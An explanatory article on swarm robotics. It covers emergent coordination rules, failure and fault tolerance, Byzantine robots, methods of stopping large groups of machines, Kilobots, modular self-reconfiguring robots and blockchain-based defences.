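# Swarms of robots and robotic modules: how they behave, how they fail and why they are hard to stop

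## What a robot swarm is and what it takes to stop one

Swarm robotics is the engineering of groups of many fairly simple robots that do a job together without a central computer directing them. Each robot senses what is nearby, exchanges short messages with the robots around it and uses this information to choose its next action. The approach is inspired by social insects such as ants. An ant that finds food recruits nestmates nearby, they recruit others, and the colony shifts its foraging to a new place without any ant giving an order. Engineers have proposed robot swarms for search and rescue, farming, environmental monitoring, local deliveries and cancer treatment, which would use machines small enough to travel inside the body. Most of these uses are still being researched. Winfield, Swana and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in operation when they wrote *On the ethical governance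 of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025), though research projects had demonstrated a number of applications.

News reports use the word "swarm" far more loosely, for almost any large group of machines that act at the same time. Used this way, it covers at least three arrangements, which differ in what coordinates the machines.

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a set of many machines that coordinate mainly by local sensing and messages between neighbours, without a central controller directing each one. A fleet is a set of machines that share software, a plan or a control centre but may not coordinate with one another. Most drone light shows use fleets, because a computer works out the flight paths beforehand and each drone follows its own. A sensor-actuator network is a set of connected devices, such as thermostats, door locks and pumps, that measure their surroundings and act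 on them, often across a building or a city. Many real systems mix these types. For example, drones may follow a central plan but use local sensing to avoid one another.

The difference between a fleet, a swarm and a sensor-actuator network matters when something goes wrong. A fleet's operator may be able to halt every vehicle with one command from the control centre, but a fault at that centre may also halt them all. A swarm has no such centre unless its designers add one. The devices in a sensor-actuator network may belong to thousands of owners, in which case nobody has authority over all of them.

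Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that results from the units' interactions and is not written into any single unit's program. Winfield and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that engineers want emergent properties in a swarm, but treat them as bugs to fix in a conventional machine.

### Three robots and one threshold

A rule simple enough to work through by hand shows how this happens. It belongs to a family that Nembrini, Winfield and Melhuish (2002) introduced in *Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Each robot drives straight ahead, regularly broadcasts a short "I am here" message and counts its neighbours, which are the robots whose messages reach it. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns 180 degrees and drives back. When the count recovers, it turns to a random heading, which keeps the group from bunching together. Short-range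 sensors prevent collisions. No robot has a map or any information about its own position or the number of other robots.

Winfield, Liu and colleagues simulated 40 robots under this rule in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*. Each robot had a radio range of 2 metres, moved at 15 centimetres a second and checked for neighbours every three seconds. In a hypothetical group of three such robots, A and B stand side by side, a metre apart, and C stands 1.5 metres north of them. All three are in range of one another, so each counts two neighbours. A and B then drive south while C drives north. If we ignore turning time, each robot covers 45 centimetres in three seconds, so the gap grows to 2.4 metres and C drops out of range.

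Suppose α is 1. C counts no neighbours, so it turns round and heads south. A and B still count each other, which meets the threshold of one, so they carry on south. All three robots now drive in the same direction at the same speed, so the gap is 2.4 metres after six seconds and still 2.4 metres after nine, and C never catches up.

Suppose instead that α is 2. A and B have each dropped to one neighbour, which is too few, so they turn back as well. After six seconds the gap has shrunk to 1.5 metres again. Each robot counts two neighbours and picks a new heading, and the group has stayed together.

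The rule itself can produce the endless chase. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, examined it with a model checker, a program that works through every sequence of moves that a simplified model allows. For three robots on a grid of five by five cells, the checker found a sequence after which all three drive south in a loop and one of them never reconnects. A robot can therefore stay lost for ever, though the check doesn't measure how often this happens.

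In the simulations reported in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, Nembrini and Winfield found that the group was still connected at the end of 85 per cent of runs with 20 robots but only 66 per cent of runs with 60. The larger group does worse because more robots mean more chances to form what graph theorists call a bridge, a single link that joins two parts of a network. If the robots at either end of a bridge have enough other neighbours, neither count falls below α when the bridge breaks, so neither robot turns back and the swarm splits in two. Nembrini and Winfield tested a remedy in which robots exchange lists of their neighbours, and a robot turns back when too few of its remaining neighbours are still in touch with the one it lost. In simulation, connectivity then held up much better as the swarm grew.

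In the 40-robot simulations, Winfield and colleagues set α to 5, 10 and 15. Higher values made the swarm denser and less spread out, and the typical robot had slightly fewer than α neighbours. Robots with few neighbours turn back and so gain links faster than they lose them, while robots with many neighbours lose links faster than they gain them. The two rates are equal close to α, so the number of neighbours settles around that value. A more cohesive swarm therefore covers less area. *Distributed and Decentralized Control and Task Allocation for Flexible Swarms* (2024) describes the strictest policy, under which robots that once sensed each other must never lose contact, and notes that it reduces the area a swarm can explore.

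Groups following such rules can also do things that are not specified in the rules. Nembrini and Winfield gave each simulated robot a light sensor that detected only whether a distant lamp lit the robot or another robot shaded it. They made every robot turn back whenever it lost contact with a lit one. The swarm moved towards the lamp, although nobody had programmed it to do so and no robot could tell which direction the lamp was in. At best, it moved at about a twenty-fifth of the speed of a robot driving straight there.

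### Why designers give up central control

One attraction of swarms is that they can grow very large. Under the turn-back rule, a robot sends messages only to its immediate neighbours, and only so many robots fit within radio range. Each robot therefore has about as much to process in a swarm of 10,000 as in a swarm of 100, which also makes it practical to run groups like the thousand-strong Kilobots, which are small laboratory robots. The other attraction is that a swarm has no single point of failure, meaning no one part whose loss would stop the whole swarm. The robots are usually interchangeable, so the rest can take over when some break. That kind of tolerance is very expensive to build into conventional machines.

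A swarm has no central plan that engineers can read in advance, so to learn what it will do they must run it, simulate it or calculate its behaviour. Simulation samples only a small part of what is possible, and exhaustive calculation soon becomes unmanageable. In one model that Antuña and colleagues checked, each robot could occupy any of 64 cells, face any of four ways and be in either of two states of motion, which makes 512 possibilities. Three robots have about 134 million combinations, and four have nearly 69 billion. Antuña and colleagues cut one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes by describing the robots' positions relative to one of the robots, but for three robots this raised the largest manageable grid only from 8 by 8 cells to 16 by 16.

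Statistics can partly solve this problem. The mathematical model that Winfield, Liu and colleagues built predicted reasonably well how many robots would, on average, have a given number of neighbours. Such an average is useful for choosing α, but an operator can't use it to predict whether a particular swarm is about to split over a particular road.

Edmund Hunt, a swarm researcher at the University of Bristol, pointed out in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that operators also find it harder to keep track of a running swarm as the number of robots rises from tens to thousands. He suggested summary figures for the whole group, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without listing its molecules. Such figures might show that something is wrong, but intervening is harder because there is no central computer to switch off and each robot can keep acting on what it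 senses locally.

### Common causes, false messages and sudden breaks

In a common-mode failure, a single cause, such as wind, a lost signal or a software fault, makes many units fail at once. For example, when Nembrini and Winfield moved from simulation to seven real robots, the robots' obstacle sensors interfered with one another because they all used the same infra-red frequency. Largely for that reason, the group typically broke up after about two minutes.

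That experiment casts doubt on a claim in the 2025 governance paper, which Winfield also co-wrote, that decentralised control leaves a swarm with no common-mode failure point. The claim is right about control, because a swarm has no central controller that could fail. But identical robots use the same sensors and software in the same weather, so a flaw in one robot is present in all of them.

A Byzantine robot is one that sends false or inconsistent information to other robots, either through a fault or by intent. The name comes from a computer science puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Under the turn-back rule, a robot that broadcast under several identities would inflate its neighbours' counts, and they would drive on when they should turn back. Designers can make a group tolerate Byzantine robots within limits.

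The percolation threshold is the density of links or blockages at which local effects suddenly spread across a whole network. If radio-equipped robots are scattered thinly over a field, a message reaches only a small cluster, but around a certain density the clusters join up and a message can hop from one side to the other. Near the threshold, losing a few more robots can break up a network that earlier losses had barely affected. Breaking up the network may not stop the swarm, because each fragment may keep following its rule.

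### Four ways to stop many machines

The most obvious method is a broadcast stop command, an order from an operator to some or all units at once. It stops only units that are within radio coverage, have a working receiver and run software that puts the order above everything else. The command also needs proof of who sent it, or anyone with a transmitter could halt the group. A swarm that coordinates without a central controller can still have such a channel. The robots in Nembrini and Winfield's laboratory coordinated over a range of 1.2 metres, but they also carried ordinary wireless networking that reached a few hundred metres, which let the experimenters start and stop them from a workstation. Where no transmitter reaches every robot, neighbours could pass the order along, but the stop then depends on the swarm being connected and on every relay passing the order on faithfully.

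A failsafe is an action, such as landing, stopping or returning, that a unit takes without an operator when it detects a fault or loses contact. In the governance paper, Winfield and colleagues imagine a force of 30 firefighting aircraft and suggest that the aircraft loiter when the swarm behaves unexpectedly. A failsafe works only if the unit notices that something is wrong and a safe action is available where it is. Noticing is the harder condition to meet in a swarm. In the three-robot example with α at 1, A and B drove away from C for ever while working as designed, so neither had a fault to detect. When a robot loses contact, the turn-back rule sends it to find the others, whereas a failsafe might require it to stop, so the designer has to decide which response takes priority.

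Operators can also give each unit a permission that expires unless they renew it, so that a unit stops even when a stop command cannot reach it. This requires a reliable clock in each unit, a renewal signal that outsiders cannot forge and a well-chosen interval. If the permission lasts ten minutes, a robot that loses contact just after a renewal keeps working for almost ten minutes. Shortening the interval to ten seconds means that a short radio fault halts the entire group, which makes the safeguard a source of common-mode failure. Machines in the air or in traffic also need a safer response to expiry than switching off.

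The remaining option is to cut off the power or physically remove the units. This works even on machines that do not respond to any message, but it takes time and access. Winfield and colleagues expect that swarms in continuous use would need charging stations, either spread over the working area or gathered in one place. Shutting these down would stop the swarm once the batteries ran out, unless the robots had another source of energy. Hunt's essay mentions that robots could use sunlight or be recharged by well-charged neighbours. Both would keep a swarm useful for longer and make it harder to stop by cutting off its power.

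Removing a swarm depends on finding the robots, reaching them and taking away enough of them. *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (2019) reports simulations in which a swarm's communication network withstood the failure of up to 70 per cent of its robots. The simulations tested one method built for that purpose, so the figure does not apply to swarms in general, but it suggests that capturing a few robots might achieve little. For accidents that cause harm, Winfield and colleagues propose extracting the whole swarm, using recovery equipment that designers would have to plan from the start. Nobody could collect trillions of microscopic robots from a patient's body by hand, so for those they propose a "stop and clear" signal, which does not yet exist. Even robots that respond to controls may take a while to gather. When Nembrini and Winfield raised the cohesion threshold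 for 40 simulated robots, the swarm took around 100,000 time steps to draw together, about four times as long as it took to spread out again.

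## A thousand small robots and machines built from modules

Most of the swarms described so far existed only in simulation, where robots seldom stall or push one another as real ones do. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University reported an experiment with 1,024 real robots, which arranged themselves into shapes on a table.

These robots, the Kilobots mentioned earlier, are 3.3 centimetres wide and contain about $14 worth of parts. Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues (2013) explain in *Kilobot* that earlier groups were small because robots were expensive. A popular research robot cost over $1,300, so laboratories usually ran about ten. Two vibrating motors move a Kilobot on stiff legs at about a centimetre a second. It cannot measure how far it has gone, so it can't even travel in a circle on its own. It communicates by bouncing infrared light off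 the table to robots up to 10 centimetres away. A robot receiving a message can use its brightness to work out the distance to the sender to within about 2 millimetres, but not the direction.

### How the robots form a shape

Every robot in the crowd carried the same program, which included a picture of the target shape. The robots started tightly packed. An experimenter then placed four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the crowd to mark where the shape should begin and which way it should face.

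The seed robots start a distance gradient, a count that rises by one each time a robot passes it on. A robot's number shows roughly how many steps it is from the seed. A robot can compare its number with its neighbours' to work out whether it is on the outer edge of the crowd, where nothing blocks its way. Some of the robots on the edge, chosen at random to prevent congestion, then creep round the outside of the crowd until they reach the seed. They do this by edge-following, which means keeping track of their distance to the robots along the edge.

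There they need to know where they are. The seed robots broadcast their fixed coordinates, and any other robot that has worked out its own position broadcasts it too. Suppose a new robot measures 5 centimetres to a robot at (0, 0) and 5 centimetres to another at (6, 0). It could be at (3, 4) or at the mirror-image point (3, −4). If it is also 5 centimetres from a third robot at (0, 8), only (3, 4) fits. If the three neighbours were in a straight line, both points would still fit, so the program requires three that are not in line.

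A robot that knows its position can check it against the picture. It follows the edge until it enters the shape, then keeps moving until it is about to leave the shape or comes close to a parked robot with the same gradient number. Then it stops for good. The shape fills up in layers, and the original crowd shrinks from the outside inwards.

Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal proved that these rules complete a large class of shapes, but the proof assumes that robots behave ideally. When a thousand real robots run for hours, rare faults are almost certain to occur, and the team found that such faults could stop the basic method completely. A robot with a dead motor blocks the robots behind it. A parked robot that gets pushed keeps broadcasting its old coordinates, so robots that arrive later and rely on them miscalculate their own positions.

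The remedy was for robots to use their distances to neighbours to detect faults they could not sense alone. If a robot is trying to move but its distances to parked robots stay the same, it is probably stuck, and it can restart its motors or signal others to go round it. If a parked robot's distances change, something has probably pushed it, and it recalculates its position.

With these checks, the full group completed two shapes in about 12 hours each, without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot. Eleven smaller experiments also succeeded. In ten of them, about 100 robots built the same rectangle with similar accuracy but packed themselves differently each time.

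The shapes were recognisable but imperfect, with small gaps and some warping overall. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Passing robots also knocked parked ones out of place and left sharp corners in the original crowd, which caused more collisions and made the corners worse. Idealised mathematical models of swarms do not predict either effect. The experiment is good evidence that a large group can work around stalled motors and accidental collisions. It did not test robots that broadcast false positions, which can do more damage than broken ones.

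### One switch for the whole table

The Kilobots find their places without a central controller, but an operator starts and stops them through an infrared transmitter that hangs over the table and reaches every robot at once. As Rubenstein and colleagues describe, the operator can also use it from a computer to pause the robots or load a new program. Reprogramming 100 robots took 35 seconds.

The same transmitter can put the entire group to sleep in a few seconds. Waking the group takes up to a minute, because a sleeping robot listens for only a hundredth of a second in each minute to save power. If each robot had a switch that took three seconds to find and flip, one person would need 50 minutes to turn off a thousand. Moving the robots by hand from one table to another takes many hours, because they must stand upright and their exposed circuits can short if they are piled up.

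A broadcast stop command works well here because every robot is within range and the operator can see whether any has failed to stop. Neither would be true if the robots were spread over a forest or a city.

Kilobots could not work in such places because they need a smooth, level, reflective surface, such as a whiteboard laid flat. They also cannot choose what they build. In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein said he eventually wanted robots that respond to their surroundings, as fire ants do when they reach water and form a bridge without being given a picture of one. He said roboticists did not really understand how to achieve that.

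### Robots that cannot move alone

*Particle robotics based on statistical mechanics of loosely coupled components* (Li, Batra and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot built from units that, unlike Kilobots, cannot move around by themselves. Each unit, or particle, is a disc that swells from 15.5 to 23.5 centimetres across and shrinks again. Magnets hold it to its neighbours loosely enough for the links to break and re-form. The particles have no individual identity, so an operator cannot send a command to a specific one. A single particle pulses on the spot, and a cluster of particles that pulse at random times wanders unpredictably.

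The cluster moves when its particles time their pulses. According to Columbia Engineering's *Robotic "Gray Goo"* (2019), each particle measures the light it receives, broadcasts the reading and uses its neighbours' readings to set the delay before its own pulse. Particles nearer a lamp start earlier, so a wave of swelling and shrinking passes from the bright side of the cluster to the dark side. The particles push and drag one another, and each wave shifts the cluster slightly towards the lamp.

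Li and colleagues demonstrated this with up to 25 physical particles. They tested steering with nine arrangements of nine or ten particles, and put the lamp in different places to check that a tilt in the floor wasn't causing the movement. Physical clusters also carried an object and got around obstacles. They tested larger groups, of up to 100,000 particles, only in simulation.

In the best-known result, also from simulation, Li and colleagues switched off randomly chosen particles in clusters of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With 20 per cent of the particles dead, the clusters still moved at 48 to 60 per cent of their full speed. A conventional robot that lost a fifth of its parts would probably not move at all. The decline was still larger than the "proportionate" one the paper describes, since losing a fifth of the particles cut the speed by roughly half. One likely reason is that dead particles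 remain attached, so the others have to drag them along.

Large clusters moved more predictably than small ones but more slowly, because several waves ran through them at once. In simulations with 1,000 particles or more, groups often broke away. Some later rejoined, while others continued at a different speed. Li and colleagues suspected that the simulated mass or stickiness of the particles caused the separations, but they had not confirmed it.

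Hod Lipson of Columbia University, who led the work with Daniela Rus of MIT, said the robot had no centralised control and no single point of failure. But the particles depend on a shared, synchronised clock, and Shuguang Li told MIT News that the system works less efficiently if the clock is disturbed. A timing fault could therefore slow every particle at once, making it a common-mode failure.

### Machines that rearrange their own bodies

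Particle robots are a simple kind of self-reconfiguring robot. These robots are made of modules that can attach and detach without human help, so they can change shape to suit the job. Engineers have worked on them since the late 1980s, when Toshio Fukuda in Japan proposed building robots from separable "cells". In M-TRAN III, a Japanese system from 2005, each module is a pair of 65-millimetre cubes joined by motors. A group of these modules can change from a four-legged walker into something like a caterpillar.

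Modular robots are most attractive where nobody can deliver spare parts, as on a long space mission. A robot could replace a broken module with a working one or turn itself into a tool that the mission lacks. But prototypes have tended to be fragile and expensive, and a robot built for one task usually does that task better.

Programmable matter would extend this idea to modules so small and numerous that together they behaved more like a material than a machine, with a shape and stiffness people could set. Researchers on *Claytronics*, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined using it to make moving physical replicas of people. Existing systems are far larger and coarser. *Intelligent matter consisting of active particles* (2025), a review, describes "granulobots", motorised rollers that hold together with magnets and can form anything from a rigid structure to a loose, flowing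 heap.

To be useful, a material of this kind must be rigid enough to carry a load, but its units must also be able to slide past one another when it changes shape. In February 2025, Matthew Devlin, Sangwoo Kim, Otger Campàs and Elliot Hawkes reported a way to do both in *Science*. They took the idea from embryos, where cells shape the body by switching tissue between solid and fluid states, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB).

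Their robots are discs with gears around the rim. A disc turns its gears to push its neighbours sideways, and when these forces are strong enough, the discs change places and that part of the group flows. When the forces drop, the discs lock together again. The group can make this switch one region at a time, so part of the structure can move while the rest stays firm. The group supported 700 newtons, about the weight of a 71-kilogram person and 500 times the weight of a single robot. Whalen, in *Robotic Material*, describes separate pillars merging into an arch that could bear a load, and a group that flowed round an object, stiffened into a wrench and turned the object.

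The group could also repair structural defects, since discs can flow into a gap. But because of that same ability, a mistaken command to soften could bring down a sound arch without breaking any robots, a hazard that ordinary building materials do not have. The demonstrations show that people can control where such a material is hard or soft, but not that it can determine for itself when softening is safe. TU Dresden's *Turning Robotic Ensembles into Smart Materials that Mimic Life* (2025) mentions machine-learning control as a promising addition rather than part of the experiment.

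### Robots that grow by taking in parts

Lipson's laboratory has since pursued a different form of repair, in which a robot takes in modules from its surroundings or from other robots. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) sets two conditions for this process. The robot must grow without physical help from any machine except robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy, other robots and robot parts from outside.

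Their module, the Truss Link, is a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so bars can join at almost any angle. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, three bars formed a triangle and three others a star, and the two shapes joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. With the stick, it moved down a ten-degree slope about two-thirds faster, at roughly 3 millimetres a second. That figure covers only successful steps, because the team left out footage in which a robot got stuck or wandered off the course.

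In every physical experiment, an operator at a keyboard controlled the bars over Wi-Fi, either by sending commands to individual bars or by starting a prepared sequence of movements. The bars had no sensors for finding one another. Each carried its own battery and processor, but in this report's terms they were modules run as a fleet, with a central server.

The team had to prepare the surroundings almost as much as the robot. They built a carpeted course 3.9 metres long, with adjustable slopes, a ledge for the diamond to crawl off and a weighted cylinder for it to lean on while folding. Over 37 attempts they moved the cylinder, flattened the carpet and let the operator practise. The robot formed its first tetrahedron on the sixth try after the last adjustment.

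To find out how much the operator contributed, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars received random commands for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of runs, helped by starting positions that placed the bars close together. No tetrahedron formed. They argue that more runs would eventually have produced one, and that the bars could "grow" on their own even by acting randomly. They base this on a success with the physical bars, which a practised operator achieved on a course adjusted to help. That success shows that a tetrahedron is possible but gives little indication of how often one would form by chance.

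In the repair experiment, a tetrahedron replaced a single "dead" bar, a more modest feat than the word "metabolism" suggests. It first attached itself to a fresh bar, then dropped the dead one, which rolled away down the slope, and toppled over twice to get the replacement into position. About six minutes after the start, it was walking again. Each bar is programmed to contract fully when its battery runs low, which pulls in its magnets and releases it from the robot. This requires enough power to run the motors, so a bar that failed suddenly might stay attached, as might one that jammed while extended.

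In another test, meant to make robots more self-sufficient, one tetrahedron stood on a raised platform and lifted flat pieces through a slot so that they could close into a second tetrahedron. The team tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final one succeeded in three of ten attempts. The robots still needed an operator and a Wi-Fi connection, and failures were commonly caused by operator mistakes, lost connections and low batteries.

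Wyder and colleagues call applications of robot metabolism "distant but inevitable". For now, the robots can grow only as far as the supply of bars allows. Each bar contains more than $200 worth of parts, and people built it, charged it and placed it where the robot could reach it. The robots cannot make new bars, and any bar that one robot takes in is unavailable to the others. Self-replicating machines, including the imagined nanomachines of "grey goo", would have to make their own parts from raw material, which none of these robots can do.

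## What a few broken or lying robots do to a swarm

Swarm researchers have often assumed that swarms tolerate faults automatically. In *Safety in Numbers* (2006), Winfield and Nembrini pointed out that researchers asserted this far more often than they supported it with theory or experiment, and asked how fault tolerance could be measured. Winfield and Jan Dyre Bjerknes later tested the assumption by making robots fail on purpose. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), they found that a partly broken robot could do much more harm than a completely dead one.

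### The robot that holds the others back

The swarm was ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, which had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot flashed infrared light so that the others could sense where it was. If a robot went more than 2.5 seconds without having to avoid a neighbour, it turned towards where it sensed the rest of the group.

As in Nembrini and Winfield's lamp simulations, each robot can sense only whether it is in the light or in another robot's shade. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, so the ones at the front move away from those behind them, towards the beacon, and the others follow. The group moved forward at about 12 centimetres a minute. Groups of fewer than five robots did not make steady progress.

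A robot that loses all power becomes an obstacle, and the others drive round it. One with faulty infrared sensors may wander off and get lost. The worst case is a robot whose motors fail while everything else works. It stays where it is but keeps flashing, so its neighbours still respond to it as a member of the group and keep turning back towards it, which holds the group back.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the group took to get clear of a failed robot. At its normal speed, it would have needed 328 seconds. One dead robot raised the average to 387 seconds, and two raised it to 453. One robot with failed motors raised it to 879 seconds. With two such robots, the average was 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs. Even in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

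Each average comes from ten runs, and the runs varied a good deal. The extra minute with one dead robot could easily be due to chance, but the extra nine minutes with one anchored robot almost certainly weren't.

### Why adding robots does not help

Four e-pucks can't do the beacon task, so a swarm will fail at it even if four robots still work. If any one robot could do the task alone, each extra robot would make failure less likely, because all of them would have to break down. For ten robots, each with an independent, even chance of breaking down, the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand.

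Engineers call this a k-out-of-N system, one that works as long as at least k of its N parts work. If robots fail independently and M is the average time before one fails, the chance that a robot is still working after time t is p = e^(−t/M). The chance that the whole system is still working is

R = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i), added up from i = k to i = N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Bjerknes and Winfield set M at eight hours, a figure that other researchers had obtained by tracking 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. Nobody had systematic data for e-pucks. With ten robots, of which at least five must work, reliability starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes, when the group has travelled some 12 metres.

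That calculation leaves out the time lost to anchored robots, which grows with the swarm. A group with four times as many robots is about twice as wide and, in this task, moves half as fast, so it takes four times as long to get clear of a broken robot. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, so the model uses 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm. Failures also become more frequent as the swarm grows. If each robot fails once every eight hours on average, a swarm of 100 has a failure every 4.8 minutes on average.

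| Robots in the swarm | Average time between failures | Time to recover from one motor failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 minutes | 15 minutes (measured) |
| 20 | 24 minutes | 29 minutes (modelled) |
| 40 | 12 minutes | 59 minutes (modelled) |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | nearly 2½ hours (modelled) |

Once a swarm has about 18 robots, failures start to arrive faster than it can recover from them. The swarm does not stop at once because, under the model's assumptions, it can cope while up to a tenth of its robots are broken. A swarm of 40 can therefore tolerate four broken robots, but between four and five fail on average during a 59-minute recovery, so its chance of keeping going in the model is only about 50 per cent. A swarm of 100 could tolerate ten, but about 26 would fail during one recovery.

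More reliable robots help a swarm much more than extra robots do. When Bjerknes and Winfield raised the robots' average time to failure from 8 hours to 24, the largest swarm that was still 90 per cent reliable grew from 20 robots to 70.

The figure of 40 robots is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The one-tenth tolerance comes from tests in which one or two robots out of ten failed, and nobody checked it in a larger swarm. The model also treats every breakdown as the worst kind of motor failure. Bjerknes and Winfield accept that the true reliability may be higher or lower, but argue that a single counterexample is enough to disprove that all swarms are robust by nature. Their result applies to tasks that need several robots at once, and would not apply to a task like litter-picking, which each robot could finish alone given enough time.

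They concluded that a large swarm needs something like an immune system, so that robots detect faulty neighbours and deal with them. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise argues that partly failed robots call for active measures because adding robots does not solve the problem. The thousand Kilobots had a simple form of fault detection, using distances to their neighbours to find stalled motors. Another research group, inspired by the synchronised flashing of fireflies, built a swarm that can detect failed robots and physically remove them. Partial failures are harder to spot, because a robot with dead motors might pass as healthy if it kept flashing on time.

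### Three robots and one liar

The anchored e-puck's flashes showed its true position, but Byzantine robots can also send false information. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published the classical result on this problem in 1982. If messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are Byzantine. A group therefore needs at least four members to cope with one liar, and a group of 24 can cope with seven.

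To see why three robots are not enough, imagine robot A tells B and C whether to go left or right, and B and C then tell each other what A said. All honest robots must make the same choice, and if A is honest, any other honest robot must do what A said.

Suppose A is honest and tells both to go left, but C lies and tells B that the order was "right". B has heard "left" from A and "right" from C, and it must go left because A is honest. Now suppose A is the liar. It tells B "left" and C "right", and C truthfully passes on what it heard. B has received the same two messages as before, so it goes left again. C has heard "right" from A and "left" from B, so by the same reasoning it goes right, and the two honest robots have gone different ways. More rounds of messages do not help, because the liar can keep its story consistent.

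Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each compare the order they received from A with the two that the others report, and follow the majority. If A is honest and one of the others lies, the two honest robots each have two correct orders against one false one, so they follow the correct order. If A is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all compare the same three orders and reach the same answer.

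This proof assumes that every member can reach every other, that messages always arrive, that the receiver knows who sent them and that the membership is fixed. Most of these assumptions change in real swarms, which can make agreement harder or easier. Digital signatures would stop C from misreporting what A said, so the 3f + 1 limit would no longer apply. Robots that estimate a quantity, such as the temperature of a lake, need to agree only roughly and may be able to check a neighbour's claim with their own sensors.

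A swarm robot can usually reach only a few neighbours, and those links keep breaking. *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics* (Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin, 2008) notes that some swarm designs avoid individual identities, which makes it hard to tell members from intruders. The paper also warns that someone could capture a robot, tamper with it and return it to the swarm. A captured robot may carry genuine security keys, so its signature proves which robot sent a message but not that the message is true.

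### Charging robots for their messages

Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and their co-workers have tried to limit the influence of such robots with a blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. A blockchain is a ledger that every participant has a copy of, protected so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. It can also hold smart contracts, programs that all participants run and whose results they agree on. In *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (2018), Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo used smart contracts to identify and exclude Byzantine robots while a swarm made a collective decision. Their method clearly outperformed an existing one when Byzantine robots were present.

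Early work of this kind used small simulated swarms or ran the blockchain on outside computers. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, ran the blockchain on as many as 24 real robots. The robots wandered over a 1.9-metre-square floor of black and white tiles and had to estimate what share of it was white, which was 25 per cent. Each robot sampled the floor once a second and could exchange data only with robots within about 10 centimetres. The Byzantine robots always reported that no tiles were white.

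To submit an estimate, a robot must pay 40 tokens. When the smart contract has received as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. From the second round on, it first throws out any estimate too far from the current average. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens paid by the rest. If 13 of 16 estimates pass, the three rejected robots lose 120 tokens in total and each of the other 13 gains about nine. Every robot also receives a small basic income so that all can take part at first, but these payments become rarer over time. Robots that keep sending bad estimates soon run out of tokens and can't submit more estimates.

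Without Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. When nine of the 24 robots (37.5 per cent) were Byzantine, it stayed below 2.2 points. In a separate test with a quarter of the robots Byzantine, the error was more than 6.5 points with plain averaging and less than 2.1 with the tokens. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. Strobel and colleagues repeated each real-robot test five times and each simulation 20 times.

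Nine lying robots out of 24 is more than the seven that the classical bound allows, but the two results do not conflict, because the messages were signed and the swarm needed only a good estimate. The Byzantine robots also lied only about the floor and did not attack the ledger. According to Strobel and colleagues, the ledger becomes untrustworthy once an attacker controls more than half the robots.

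The method needed little storage or bandwidth. Over ten simulated hours with 120 robots, the ledger grew to 73.6 megabytes, small enough for the robots' memory cards to hold several weeks of records. Sharing it used less than 1 per cent of the Wi-Fi capacity. However, each robot needed an added single-board computer, which is far more computing power than a Kilobot has. New blocks of entries were at least 15 seconds apart, too slow for avoiding collisions, and the swarm took longer to settle on an answer when it had more Byzantine robots. In one simulation, two honest robots sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots for the rest of the run.

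A blockchain also puts some central control back into a swarm. The rules for the group's decision are in one shared contract, which operators can replace without reprogramming every robot. This makes the swarm easier to correct, but a mistake in the contract would affect every robot at once, which is a common-mode failure.

### Liars that behave well at first

A robot that reports accurately until it has gained some influence is much harder to catch than one that reports zero white tiles every time. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes a swarm that trains a shared machine-learning model and, to protect itself, rewards robots with tokens for useful contributions. "Smart" Byzantine robots first sent models that followed the current trend of the training, which earned them tokens to spend on manipulating the result later. When there were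 three or more of these robots, they consistently collected more tokens than the honest ones, which gave them control of the swarm.

The tile-counting swarm has a related weakness. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated lying robots that always reported 9 percentage points less than the current average. They give the filter's cut-off as 10 points, so these reports passed, and each round lowered the average further.

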